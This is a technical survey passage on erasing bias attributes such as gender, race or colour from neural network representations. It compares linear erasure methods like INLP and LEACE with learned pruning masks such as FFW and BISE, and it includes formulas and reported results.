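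### Projections along learned directions

A neuron mask multiplies z by a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. This is a projection that removes some coordinate axes and keeps the rest. One can also project out any other direction w:

$$z \;\mapsto\; z - \frac{w^\top z}{w^\top w}\,w$$

In the example with 768 redundant neurons, projecting out w = (1, …, 1) subtracts the average of all neurons from each one, which cancels b and leaves only noise. This removes one dimension out of 768, whereas a neuron mask had to delete nearly all the neurons. In the superposition example, projecting out the second feature's direction removes that feature and leaves the other two on opposite sides of zero. They can still be told apart as long as they are rarely active together.

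The right direction is hard to find. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict b, projects out the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what is left until no linear classifier succeeds. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, while ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%.

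The number of rounds INLP needs is poor evidence of how widely an attribute is spread. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable protection against linear classifiers with a single projection along the difference between group averages.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one direction can be enough. They prove that no linear predictor of b can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every neuron has zero covariance with b:

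$$\Sigma_{zb} = \mathrm{Cov}(z, b) = 0$$

This is equivalent to z having the same average for every value of b. One direction follows because, for a convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as well when each vector is replaced by the average for its value of b. If those averages are all equal, the predictor's output is constant.

A projection P satisfies the condition if and only if PΣ_zb = 0. If b has two values, Σ_zb is a single vector, so removing one direction is enough. But a neuron mask must delete every neuron whose average differs even slightly between the two groups, which could easily be most of the neurons in a trained network.

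Many projections satisfy the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes z least on average:

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{zb}} W\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z])$$

Here W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions. P_{WΣ_zb} picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with b, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from z. The formula turns the earlier pair of neurons, y + b and y − b, into (y, y). It also turns the pair 1.5y + 0.5b and 1.5y − 0.5b, which no weight mask on that layer could fix, into (1.5y, 1.5y).

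Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT vectors of short biographies, with profession as the task and gender as b. Erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and it reduced the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158, so linearly erasing gender from the vectors doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

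### Does a non-linear encoder rule out linear erasure?

Nahon and colleagues argue that any linear mapping of z is "potentially unsuitable" for removing bias information because the encoder is non-linear. This is too strong as an argument about the classifier head, which applies only a linear layer to z, however non-linearly z depends on the image. A bottleneck neuron mask is also a linear map of z, so by the same argument it would be potentially unsuitable too.

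Ravfogel and colleagues argue the opposite, that a linear head can't take b into account if no linear classifier can predict b from z. This is nearly right, but zero covariance only makes the head's *average scores* equal across groups. Suppose z is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise when b = +1, and −2 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise when b = −1. Both averages are zero, but z is positive a third of the time in the first group and two thirds in the second, so a head that predicts from the sign of z would still treat the groups differently.

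Nahon and colleagues' worry is better founded if the goal is to prevent any classifier, linear or not, from predicting b. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender to 49.3%, a small non-linear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. In the chest X-ray study, a non-linear classifier could predict race from some models' vectors when a linear one could not.

A neuron mask can even work perfectly where LEACE does nothing. Let s be a random sign, independent of b, and let the two neurons be z₁ = bs and z₂ = s. Neither covaries with b, so LEACE leaves them unchanged, although their product is b. Deleting z₁ removes b completely and keeps s.

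A linear map can be chosen by a non-linear criterion, though. Öztürk and colleagues apply a linear map to face vectors and rescale the result to unit length, but they train the map against a non-linear gender classifier. The strongest of four kinds of attacker then predicted gender with at most 52.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The vectors still matched 82.4% of pairs of photographs of the same person, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method at that level of leakage. *Shielded Representations* (2023) does not use a linear map and instead moves each vector along the gradient of a non-linear probe.

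Neither method has a guarantee like LEACE's. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every non-linear classifier from predicting b without destroying the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

### What erasure costs when the attribute and the task are correlated

Ravfogel and colleagues measured the loss in task performance on tweets. The task was to classify sentiment as positive or negative, and b was the author's race, inferred from dialect. They varied the share of positive tweets written by black authors while keeping both labels balanced overall. The gap is again the difference between groups in how often the classifier correctly recognises a class.

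| Share of positive tweets by black authors | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after INLP | Gap before INLP | Gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The classifier had gained some of the lost accuracy by using race as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 76% it achieved when race was no help, so the projection must have removed information about sentiment as well.

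*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why linear erasure does this. Suppose a linear score for a two-class task separates the classes by d on average, whichever value b has. Let Δ again be the difference between the groups in the probability that y = 1, with the higher probability in the b = 1 group. That group's average score would normally be higher by Δd, because a larger share of its examples are positive. Zero covariance requires the group averages to be equal, so the scores in the b = 1 group have to shift down by Δd. The distance between positives with b = 1 and negatives with b = 0 then shrinks to (1 − Δ)d.

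In the medical example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and b is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one, so Δ is about 0.77. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and d = 3. Without the shift, a random positive image outscores a random negative one 98% of the time. With the shift, a positive image with a tube outscores a negative image without one only 69% of the time.

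The shift also reveals the attribute, because among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube now have lower scores. He et al. prove that if y and b are correlated, a representation with a usable linear signal for the task cannot hide b from linear predictors both in the whole population and within each class. On the X-rays, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE erasure, even though an attacker using the erased vectors predicted tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

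*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes SPLINCE, which aims to limit the damage by adding to LEACE the requirement that the covariance between z and y stay the same. He and colleagues' result also applies to SPLINCE, and an unregularised linear head retrained afterwards gives the same predictions as it would with LEACE. SPLINCE might still be useful with a frozen head like the one in a pruned network, since that head can't adapt to the erased vectors.

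TC-LEACE, the method proposed by He and colleagues, removes only the covariance between z and b within each class and does not aim to hide b in the whole population. This means removing at most two directions when both labels have two values. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was about the same as with LEACE.

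The other way to avoid the forced shift is to fit the eraser on balanced data, where Δ is zero.

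## How is a mask learned that keeps the task and suppresses the attribute?

Nahon and colleagues' pruning method, FFW, learns its mask on balanced data. They train a vanilla network on biased images, fix all its weights, and then learn the mask on a second dataset in which the task label y and the bias attribute b are independent. For Biased-MNIST, the second dataset has 60,000 images with ρ = 0.1. They use 60% of it to learn the mask, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

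FFW gives every weight in the encoder a number m, its *gate parameter*, and adjusts all these numbers by gradient descent. Trying masks one by one is infeasible, because a network with 531,210 weights has 2^531,210 weight masks.

### A gate that closes gradually

The masked network replaces each weight w with

$$\hat w = w\cdot\left[\Theta(-m)\cdot 2\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right)+\Theta(m)\right]$$

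Here Θ is a step function (1 for positive numbers, 0 for negative ones), σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, and τ is a *temperature*. If m is positive, the multiplier in brackets is 1 and the weight is unchanged. If m is negative, the multiplier is 2σ(m/τ), which lies between 0 and 1. For m = −0.5 it is 0.76 at τ = 1, 0.24 at τ = 0.25 and 0.013 at τ = 0.1. So a negative gate only weakens its weight at first and practically deletes it once the temperature is low. In the neuron version, each neuron has one gate parameter, and the same formula gives the multiplier for its output.

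Masks of this kind predate FFW. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) multiplies each weight by σ(βs), where s is the gate parameter and β grows during training. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) applies that mask to a network with fixed weights and starts every s at 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, this initially halves every masked weight. The factor of 2 in FFW's formula avoids this, so the masked network starts out identical to the vanilla one.

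In the FFW paper, the description of the gate starts every m at 0, but the pseudocode starts every m at 1. The mismatch was already in the version Nahon and colleagues released in March 2024. Both values give a multiplier of 1 (for m = 0, this requires counting Θ(0) as ½), but the choice may still affect the result. In *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, lower starting values led to sparser networks.

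Gradient descent needs the slope of the multiplier to adjust m, but that slope is zero for any positive m, so a gate that starts positive would never change. FFW avoids this with the *straight-through estimator*, a heuristic that Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) describe in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. The network computes its output with the real step function, but the gradient calculation treats the step as having a slope of 1. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), which also learns masks for fixed weights, points out that the resulting errors don't accumulate from layer to layer, because each gradient path contains at most one such estimator.

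Applying the estimator literally to both step functions in FFW's formula gives a positive gate a slope of 1 − 2σ(m/τ), which is negative and equals −0.46 at m = 1 and τ = 1. If a smaller multiplier would improve the objective, gradient descent would then raise m, which is the wrong direction. At m = 0 the slope is +0.25, so a gate that starts there moves the right way. Nahon and colleagues don't write out this derivative, and their code may handle it differently, but the formula as printed works better when gates start at 0.

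### Cooling the gates

FFW starts at τ = 1 and adjusts the gates until performance on the validation images stops improving. It then halves τ and continues. After seven halvings, a gate at −0.5 is effectively closed, while one at −0.005 still has a multiplier of 0.69, so only gates close to zero remain partly open. FFW stops when the network performs as well at the current τ as at τ = 0, where every negative gate is fully closed.

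*SparseForge* (2026), a pruning method for language models, also lowers its temperature geometrically, because an abrupt jump from a soft mask to a binary one is harmful. It also penalises mask values between 0 and 1, and briefly fine-tunes the weights once the mask is final. FFW has no fine-tuning to repair the damage from such a jump, so its stopping rule is important.

### What the gates and the bias head each minimise

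To tell the gates what to suppress, Nahon and colleagues attach an auxiliary bias head to the bottleneck. It has as many parameters as the classifier head and learns to predict b from z. The gates then minimise

$$J = \mathcal{L}(y,\hat y)+\gamma\, I(b,\hat b)$$

The first term is the task loss, a cross-entropy that is low when the network gives the correct digit a high probability. The second is an estimate of the mutual information between the true attribute b and the bias head's prediction b̂, weighted by γ.

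| Part of the network | What it learns to minimise |
|---|---|
| Encoder weights and classifier head | Nothing, because they stay fixed |
| Bias head | Its own error in predicting b |
| Gates | Task loss plus γ times the information term |

The gradient of the information term has to pass back through the bias head to reach the gates, but it must not update the head. Otherwise training could lower the term by making the head worse at predicting the bias, and z would keep all its bias information. The head's own training error must not reach the gates, because it would train them to let more bias information through. *Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* introduced this arrangement in IRENE, which trains the encoder's weights, whereas FFW trains gates instead.

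Nahon and colleagues treat the bias head's accuracy as an upper bound on the bias information that the classifier head can use. De Moura Matos and colleagues examine when such a bound holds. The difference between the two amounts of information is

$$I(b;\hat b)-I(b;\hat y)=H(b\mid\hat y)-H(b\mid\hat b)$$

If the bias head is perfect, b̂ leaves no uncertainty about b, so the last term is zero. The difference then can't be negative, and the bound holds. The paper acknowledges that a perfect head can't always be ensured. The problem is more serious than that, because the gates are supposed to make the head fail. If the head's output becomes independent of b, I(b; b̂) is zero even though the classifier's predictions may still contain information about b.

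### A mutual information with a gradient

Calculating the mutual information between b and a predicted label requires a table of how often each prediction occurs with each true value of b. Normally, each image in a batch of n adds 1/n to one cell, in the row of the class with the highest score. A small change in the scores usually leaves the table unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow.

Tartaglione replaces the single predicted label with the head's *softmax* output, the probabilities that it assigns to all the classes. Each image's 1/n is now divided among the rows in proportion to those probabilities. If sᵢ(k) is the probability that the head assigns to value i for image k, the table and the information term are

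$$p(i,j)=\frac1n\sum_{k:\,b_k=j}s_i(k),\qquad I=\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)\log_2\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

with p(i) and p(j) as the row and column totals. Take a batch that is half red and half green, and a head that gives the correct colour a probability of 90% on every image. The two correct cells each contain 0.45 and the other two 0.05, so the result is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits. Every cell changes smoothly with the head's scores, and the scores change smoothly with z.

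The measure is zero exactly when the head's average output is the same for every value of b. Tartaglione describes minimisation as driving the head towards equal probabilities for all classes, which is one way to reach zero. The measure is also zero if the head outputs "70% red" for every image, or if its outputs vary from image to image but have the same average for red and green images.

### Why a head that is always wrong has learned everything

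Tartaglione explains why choosing the gates that maximise the bias head's error fails for an attribute with two values. A head that always answers "red" for green and "green" for red has 0% accuracy, but reversing its answers gives the correct colour every time. If the two colours are equally frequent, its answers carry one full bit of information about the colour, as much as a perfect head's.

With ten colours, the amount of colour information left in the head's wrong answers depends on the kind of mistake. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine colours, each answer only rules out one colour and carries log₂ 10 − log₂ 9, or 0.15 bits. If the head consistently gives a different wrong answer for each colour, its answers still carry all 3.32 bits. Penalising mutual information avoids this problem, because a reliably wrong prediction gets the same penalty as a reliably right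 one.

### A head that is always right can score almost zero

The softmax version has its own weakness, because it depends on how confident the head is, while the predicted label depends only on which probability is highest. The table shows the formula's result for a head that always gives the higher probability to the correct one of two equally frequent values. These figures were calculated directly from the formula and do not appear in the IRENE or FFW papers.

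| Probability given to the correct value | Information in the predicted label | Softmax measure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| 60% | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |
| 51% | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |

The gates can therefore lower the information term by making the head less confident, without removing any information. If a mask weakens the colour signal in z by a factor of about 115 and the head stays the same, the head's confidence falls from 99% to 51%, but its accuracy is still 100%. The gradient also shrinks, because a given change in confidence affects the measure about 55 times less at 51% than at 90%. Further training then does little to remove the remaining signal.

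Training the bias head counteracts this. Its loss is high at 51% confidence, so it learns larger weights and becomes confident again. The weakness matters most when the gates change faster than the head can adapt. A low information term at the end of training may mean that the colour is gone, or only that the head hasn't adapted yet, so a fresh probe is needed to check whether the colour remains.

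### How strongly to penalise the attribute

Nahon and colleagues tried six values of γ with weight masks on a Biased-MNIST network trained at ρ = 0.99. Before pruning, this network had 88.5% task accuracy, and a bias head predicted the colour with 98.5% accuracy. The results are averages over three runs.

| γ | Task accuracy | Accuracy of the bias head | Weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.17% | 21.49% | 39.7% |
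| 5 | 98.07% | 15.94% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 97.79% | 15.74% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 97.52% | 17.10% | 46.9% |
| 50 | 93.68% | 16.02% | 51.8% |
| 200 | 23.31% | 10.61% | 52.1% |

They chose γ = 10 for all their other experiments. Between γ = 5 and γ = 50, the bias head's accuracy hardly changes and stays above the 10% expected from guessing, so a stronger penalty gains nothing there. At γ = 200 it gets close to 10%, but the task is lost in most runs. (The standard deviation of the task accuracy is almost 20 points.)

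From γ = 50 to γ = 200, task accuracy falls by 70 points while sparsity rises by only 0.3. Nahon and colleagues connect the loss of accuracy with the rise in sparsity, but the objective suggests a better explanation. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a task loss of ln 10, or 2.3. At γ = 200, accepting that loss reduces the total if it lowers the information term by just 0.012, compared with 0.23 at γ = 10.

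Which weights are deleted matters more than how many. Deleting the smallest 50% of the weights, a standard way to compress networks, left the bias head with 99.0% accuracy. But the accuracies in the table come from the bias head that the gates were trained against, so they have the weakness described above.

### BISE: hard gates and a biased training set

Balanced data is often unavailable, and someone who had plenty of it could simply have trained the network on it. De Moura Matos and colleagues therefore learn masks on the same biased images that produced the vanilla network. Their method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), puts one gate on each filter or neuron throughout the encoder. If h is the output of such a unit, the masked output is

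$$\hat h = h\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\sigma(m/\tau)\ge 0.5\}$$

The expression in braces is true exactly when m is at least 0, so from the start each unit is either fully present or fully absent. This avoids FFW's problem of switching from a soft mask to a binary one. All gates start at 0, so every unit is kept at first.

The temperature has no effect on the output here, but it can affect how the gates learn. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026), which also uses hard gates, computes the gradient as if each gate were the sigmoid inside it. If BISE does the same, the slope for a gate is σ(m/τ)(1 − σ(m/τ))/τ. For m = 0.5, this falls from 0.24 at τ = 1 to 0.07 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01, while for m = 0 it grows from 0.25 to 25. Lowering the temperature would therefore keep gates with m far from zero from changing, while gates with m near zero could still change.

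BISE halves τ every ten epochs (passes through the training data) and stops when τ is below 0.001, which takes 100 epochs. After each halving, the bias head trains alone for 50 epochs to adapt to the new mask. On Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.99, stopping at τ = 0.01 gave the same accuracy and sparsity, and training the head for one epoch after each halving lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, task accuracy does not measure whether more colour information got through the mask because the head was poorly trained.

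Learning the mask on biased data also makes the information term hard to interpret. At ρ = 0.99 the digit carries almost all the colour information, so penalising colour information also penalises recognising digits. De Moura Matos and colleagues propose computing the term only over bias-conflicting images. They propose this for the information in the predictions ŷ, before they replace ŷ with the output of the bias head. Among conflicting images, the digit only rules out the colour it is usually paired with, which provides 0.15 bits of information about colour, so most of the unwanted penalty disappears.

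### Making 600 images count for 90% of the loss

The task loss needs a correction too, because a network can label 99% of the training images correctly by using colour. BISE multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that depends on the image's group, which is again one combination of y and b.

Suppose there are C classes and C values of b. Balanced data would give each of the C² groups a share of 1/C². In the biased data, each of the C aligned groups has a share of ρ/C. Each of the C(C − 1) conflicting groups has a share of (1 − ρ)/(C(C − 1)), if the conflicting images are spread evenly. Dividing the share that a group should have by the share it does have gives the weights

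$$r_{\text{aligned}}=\frac{1/C^2}{\rho/C}=\frac{1}{C\rho},\qquad r_{\text{conflicting}}=\frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}$$

De Moura Matos and colleagues derive the same formulas by requiring that the weights average 1 over the dataset and that they are all equal when ρ = 1/C.

For C = 10 and ρ = 0.99, each aligned image has a weight of 0.101 and each conflicting image a weight of 90. In a training set of 60,000 images, the 600 conflicting ones then account for 90% of the total weight, the same share as in balanced data. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on balanced data, provided the images in each group are typical of that group.

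The weighted loss is much noisier, though. The 60,000 weighted images have an effective sample size of about 740 equally weighted images, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. A batch of 100 images, the size used to train the vanilla network, contains no conflicting images 37% of the time. With so few conflicting images, one gate per filter is safer than one per weight.

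Park and colleagues show theoretically that sampling more bias-conflicting data makes it possible to identify spurious weights. Weighting the images affects the average loss similarly but adds no new examples.

CelebA needs a different formula because blond people are a minority in it. BISE gives each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender a quarter of the total weight, so each of the 1,387 blond men in the training set has a weight of about 29. For Multi-Color MNIST, BISE uses two bias heads, one for each side of the background, and gives equal total weight to the four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours. This doesn't fully imitate balanced data, where both colours would conflict with the digit in 81% of images rather than a quarter.

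### Which part of the objective does the work

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested the two additions separately on Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.99, where the vanilla network had 88.9% accuracy on balanced images. The ± values are standard deviations over three runs.

| Weighted task loss | Information term | Accuracy on balanced images | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 91.9 ± 0.7% | 5.8 ± 2.6% |
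| yes | no | 96.0 ± 0.4% | 18.5 ± 6.5% |
| no | yes | 91.1 ± 0.5% | 18.7 ± 0.5% |
| yes | yes | 96.1 ± 0.5% | 20.9 ± 4.4% |

Weighting the loss raises accuracy by about four points. The information term makes no clear difference to accuracy, and De Moura Matos and colleagues conclude that it contributes by making the network sparser. Without the weighting, the term clearly increases sparsity, from 5.8% to 18.7%. With the weighting, the increase is only 2.4 points, well within the variation between runs. So the part of BISE that explicitly targets bias information has little measurable effect in the complete method, at least on this dataset and with γ = 1.

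The version of BISE in the third row has an information term and an unweighted loss, as FFW does, but it scored about ten points higher than the 80.6% FFW reached when De Moura Matos and colleagues ran it on biased data. Some of BISE's other changes, such as the hard gates or the smaller γ, must therefore matter as well, but the ablation doesn't separate their effects.

The accuracies in the ablation also depend on some balanced data. BISE learns its gates on biased images, but when a balanced validation set is available, De Moura Matos and colleagues use it to choose the best mask from training. The complete method scored 96.1% with the mask chosen this way and 95.7% with the mask from the last step, so the selection made little difference there, but they don't report last-step results for the other rows of the ablation.

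To check the gates, De Moura Matos and colleagues ranked the filters by m and deleted different numbers of them, starting with the lowest. The pruned network beat the vanilla one only over a range of sparsity levels around that of the learned mask. Deleting the filters with the smallest weights instead never produced a network that beat the vanilla one. They also updated the averages stored in the batch-normalisation layers, which use them to rescale each filter's output. These averages become inaccurate once other filters are deleted. Updating them raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.3% without changing the convolutional weights.

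Both FFW and BISE require b for every image used to learn the mask. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested a version without these labels. They trained a second network for one epoch, by which point it had mostly learned colour, and used its predictions in place of b. On Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.99, this version reached 95.8%. Le et al., in *Out of Spuriousity*, also avoid attribute labels. They observe that ordinary training clusters images in the representation by spurious attribute as well as by class, and they extract a subnetwork using a contrastive loss that breaks up the attribute clusters and leaves only the class clusters.

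## Do weight masks outperform neuron masks when both are tried?

FFW can learn either kind of mask with the same objective, gate formula and balanced images, so Nahon and colleagues could compare the two directly. Each pair in the table below gives the neuron mask's result and then the weight mask's, both as percentages.

| Data | Task accuracy, vanilla | Task accuracy, pruned | Accuracy of the bias head | Sparsity |
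|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased-MNIST, ρ = 0.99 | 88.46 | 97.63 / 97.79 | 16.89 / 15.74 | 45.78 / 46.50 |
| Biased-MNIST, ρ = 0.995 | 74.23 | 96.68 / 97.30 | 19.03 / 17.14 | 47.07 / 44.62 |
| Biased-MNIST, ρ = 0.997 | 46.04 | 92.46 / 89.36 | 22.59 / 27.84 | 38.40 / 36.47 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 80.42 | 86.95 / 87.08 | 48.00 / 50.00 | 49.11 / 49.11 |
| CelebA, eyeglasses | 98.42 | 98.28 / 98.58 | 49.35 / 48.66 | 46.43 / 46.58 |
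| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.95 | 43.03 | 60.97 / 61.48 | 10.40 / 10.47 | 5.31 / 5.32 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.98 | 29.92 | 59.20 / 58.80 | 10.43 / 10.85 | 3.14 / 3.19 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.99 | 23.90 | 57.92 / 58.25 | 10.38 / 9.77 | 2.33 / 2.73 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.995 | 20.50 | 52.02 / 51.57 | 10.65 / 10.03 | 5.26 / 6.93 |

Weight masks have the higher task accuracy in six of the nine rows. Nine coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about half of the time. On average, neuron masks are 0.2 points ahead, but only because of the row for ρ = 0.997. (At ρ = 0.999, both kinds of mask fail, with accuracies of 20% and 22%.)

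Most of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs, where Nahon and colleagues report it. On Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.99, the gap is 0.16 points, while the standard deviation is 1.02 for the neuron mask and 0.30 for the weight mask. The clearest gap is on Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.95, where the weight mask is 0.51 points ahead and both standard deviations are about 0.4. With three runs each, this gap is 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

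The largest gap, 3.1 points at ρ = 0.997, has no reported standard deviation. BISE's accuracy at the same correlation level had a standard deviation of 3.2 points when De Moura Matos and colleagues used the mask from the last training step, so ordinary variation could explain this gap too. If the gap is real, the search for a weight mask must have missed a better one, because every neuron mask is also a weight mask. The neuron mask had higher task accuracy here, and its bias head was less successful. The weight version had to set about 530,000 gates using 36,000 balanced images, so it may have got stuck on a poor mask or fitted accidental patterns.

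How a mask is learned matters much more than whether it removes neurons or weights. Like FFW's neuron masks, BISE's masks delete whole units, but BISE learns them on biased images. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.99, BISE reached 23.1%, almost 35 points below FFW's neuron masks. On CelebA hair colour, it reached 89.7%, higher than both FFW's neuron masks and its weight masks.

Sparsity is a poor indicator of how much bias there was to remove. In the eyeglasses network, the bias head performed at chance before pruning, yet both masks deleted about 46% of the network and changed its accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, deleting 2% to 7% of the network raised accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

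### Which neurons did FFW mask?

Nahon and colleagues themselves argue that masking bottleneck neurons is unlikely to work. These results would contradict that argument only if all the neuron gates were at the bottleneck.

The notation is ambiguous about where the neuron gates apply. The formula for the neuron version multiplies zⱼ by a gate, and z is the symbol for the bottleneck vector. But in the pseudocode, Nahon and colleagues attach the neuron gates to the encoder, like the weight gates, and describe the result as a mask on the encoder.

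The reported sparsity on CelebA, 49.11%, also suggests that the gates covered layers before the bottleneck. The network there is ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Its last convolutional layer has about 2.4 million of the network's 11.2 million weights, so deleting all 512 bottleneck neurons would remove only 21% of the weights. Nor can 49.11% be a share of the bottleneck neurons, since 251 of 512 is 49.02% and 252 is 49.22%.

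FFW's neuron masks could therefore delete units in early layers, before the network had mixed the attribute with the task. Deleting units before that point is what worked in the earlier example with two mixed neurons. Nahon and colleagues also plot the deleted parameters by layer, but don't specify the kind of mask. The deletions are spread over all layers on CelebA but concentrated in the first few on Corrupted-CIFAR10. The researchers take this concentration as a possible sign that the bias in Corrupted-CIFAR10 is simple, much like a filter applied to the image.

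So the good results for neuron masks don't support or refute the argument about the bottleneck. Neither the FFW paper nor the BISE paper reports a learned mask that covers only the bottleneck. The closest evidence is Wang, Liu and Wang's deletion of CLIP dimensions, but they scored each dimension separately, and a learned mask might have found a better combination.

A direct test would need four masks for the same network: neuron gates and weight gates, each applied to the last encoder layer alone and throughout the encoder. If Nahon and colleagues are right, neuron gates on the last layer alone should do clearly worse than neuron gates throughout. Comparing the two kinds on the last layer would then show whether deleting individual weights instead of whole neurons can make up for pruning only one layer.

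### Masking BERT's weights and hidden units

Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) made a second direct comparison, on text, in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*. They learned two masks for BERT for each pair of attributes, without changing its weights, to get two representations of the same text. For example, one representation would capture whether a film review is positive and the other would capture the film's genre.

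If h is the input to a layer and W its weight matrix, the two kinds of mask give

$$h'_{\text{weight}} = h\,(W \odot M), \qquad h'_{\text{hidden}} = (h \odot M)\,W$$

Masking a hidden unit has the same effect on the layer as deleting all the weights applied to its output, so a weight mask can again reproduce any neuron mask. Both kinds of mask covered the last six of BERT's twelve layers, so the comparison changes the size of the pieces removed but not their location.

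In the training data, the labels were correlated with film genre or the author's race. Among the film reviews, 85% of those about dramas were positive and 85% of those about horror films were negative. Zhang and colleagues sampled a set of tweets so that 85% of those by authors who identified as Black were labeled "toxic", compared with 15% of those by white authors. The test sets had no such correlations.

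To learn the masks, Zhang and colleagues used sets of three texts. The reviews x₀ and x₁ share a sentiment but not a genre, while x₀ and x₂ share a genre but not a sentiment. If z₀, z₁ and z₂ are their representations under the sentiment mask, the loss for that mask is

$$\max\left(\lVert z_0 - z_1\rVert - \lVert z_0 - z_2\rVert + 2,\; 0\right)$$

The sentiment mask's loss reaches zero once x₀ is closer to x₁, the review with the same sentiment, than to x₂, the review with the same genre, by at least 2. The genre mask has the same loss with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. Using these sets of three also counteracts the correlation between sentiment and genre in the data, because at least one review in every set is bias-conflicting, while such reviews make up only 15% of the training data. For example, if x₀ is a positive review of a drama, x₁ must be a positive review of a horror film and x₂ a negative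 review of a drama, both of which are bias-conflicting.

For these datasets, the objective also includes an ordinary classification loss for each attribute and a penalty for every weight or unit that both masks keep. It has no term that directly penalises a classifier's ability to predict the unwanted attribute, whereas FFW and BISE have an information term that does.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the masked network and trained a new probe on uncorrelated data to predict the unwanted attribute. Each pair in the table gives the task accuracy and then the probe's accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing. "Adversarial training" updates BERT's weights to make a second classifier fail at predicting the attribute.

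| Task and unwanted attribute | Weight mask | Hidden-unit mask | Adversarial training | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, with genre unwanted | 88.0 / 72.0 | 88.0 / 79.0 | 86.8 / 80.3 | 87.5 / 85.5 |
| Genre, with sentiment unwanted | 87.0 / 73.0 | 85.0 / 79.0 | 85.0 / 75.5 | 87.3 / 86.0 |
| Toxicity, with race unwanted | 70.4 / 59.8 | 71.4 / 63.5 | 70.2 / 67.0 | 70.4 / 93.0 |

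Weight masks leaked less bias information than neuron masks in all three comparisons, with probe accuracy 3.7 to 7 points lower. The probe's margin above chance (50%) was about a quarter smaller each time. Neither kind of mask was consistently better on task accuracy. They tied on sentiment, weight masks were better on genre, and neuron masks were better on toxicity.

These three comparisons are the best evidence that finer masks remove more information, but the evidence is limited. Two of them use the same film reviews with the attributes swapped, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. The effect of other settings gives a rough idea of how large a gap has to be to matter. Changing the margin in the loss from 0.5 to 5 lowered the weight mask's leakage of genre by 4.5 points, from 74.8% to 70.3%. The gap between the two kinds of mask is larger than that on the same task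 (7 points) but smaller for race (3.7 points).

The penalty on overlapping masks may also favour weight masks. If sentiment and genre both depend on the same hidden unit, either both hidden-unit masks keep it and incur the penalty, or one mask drops it. Two weight masks can keep different weights of that unit and avoid the penalty. FFW learns only one mask and has no such penalty, so its weight masks wouldn't have this advantage. FFW's results also can't show whether its weight masks leak less, because its bias-head accuracies come from the head the gates were trained against, not from a fresh probe.

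Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of layers that the weight mask covered. For sentiment, they got:

| | Last 3 layers | Last 6 layers | Last 9 layers | All 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 86.3% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Leakage of genre | 73.5% | 72.0% | 72.8% | 72.3% |

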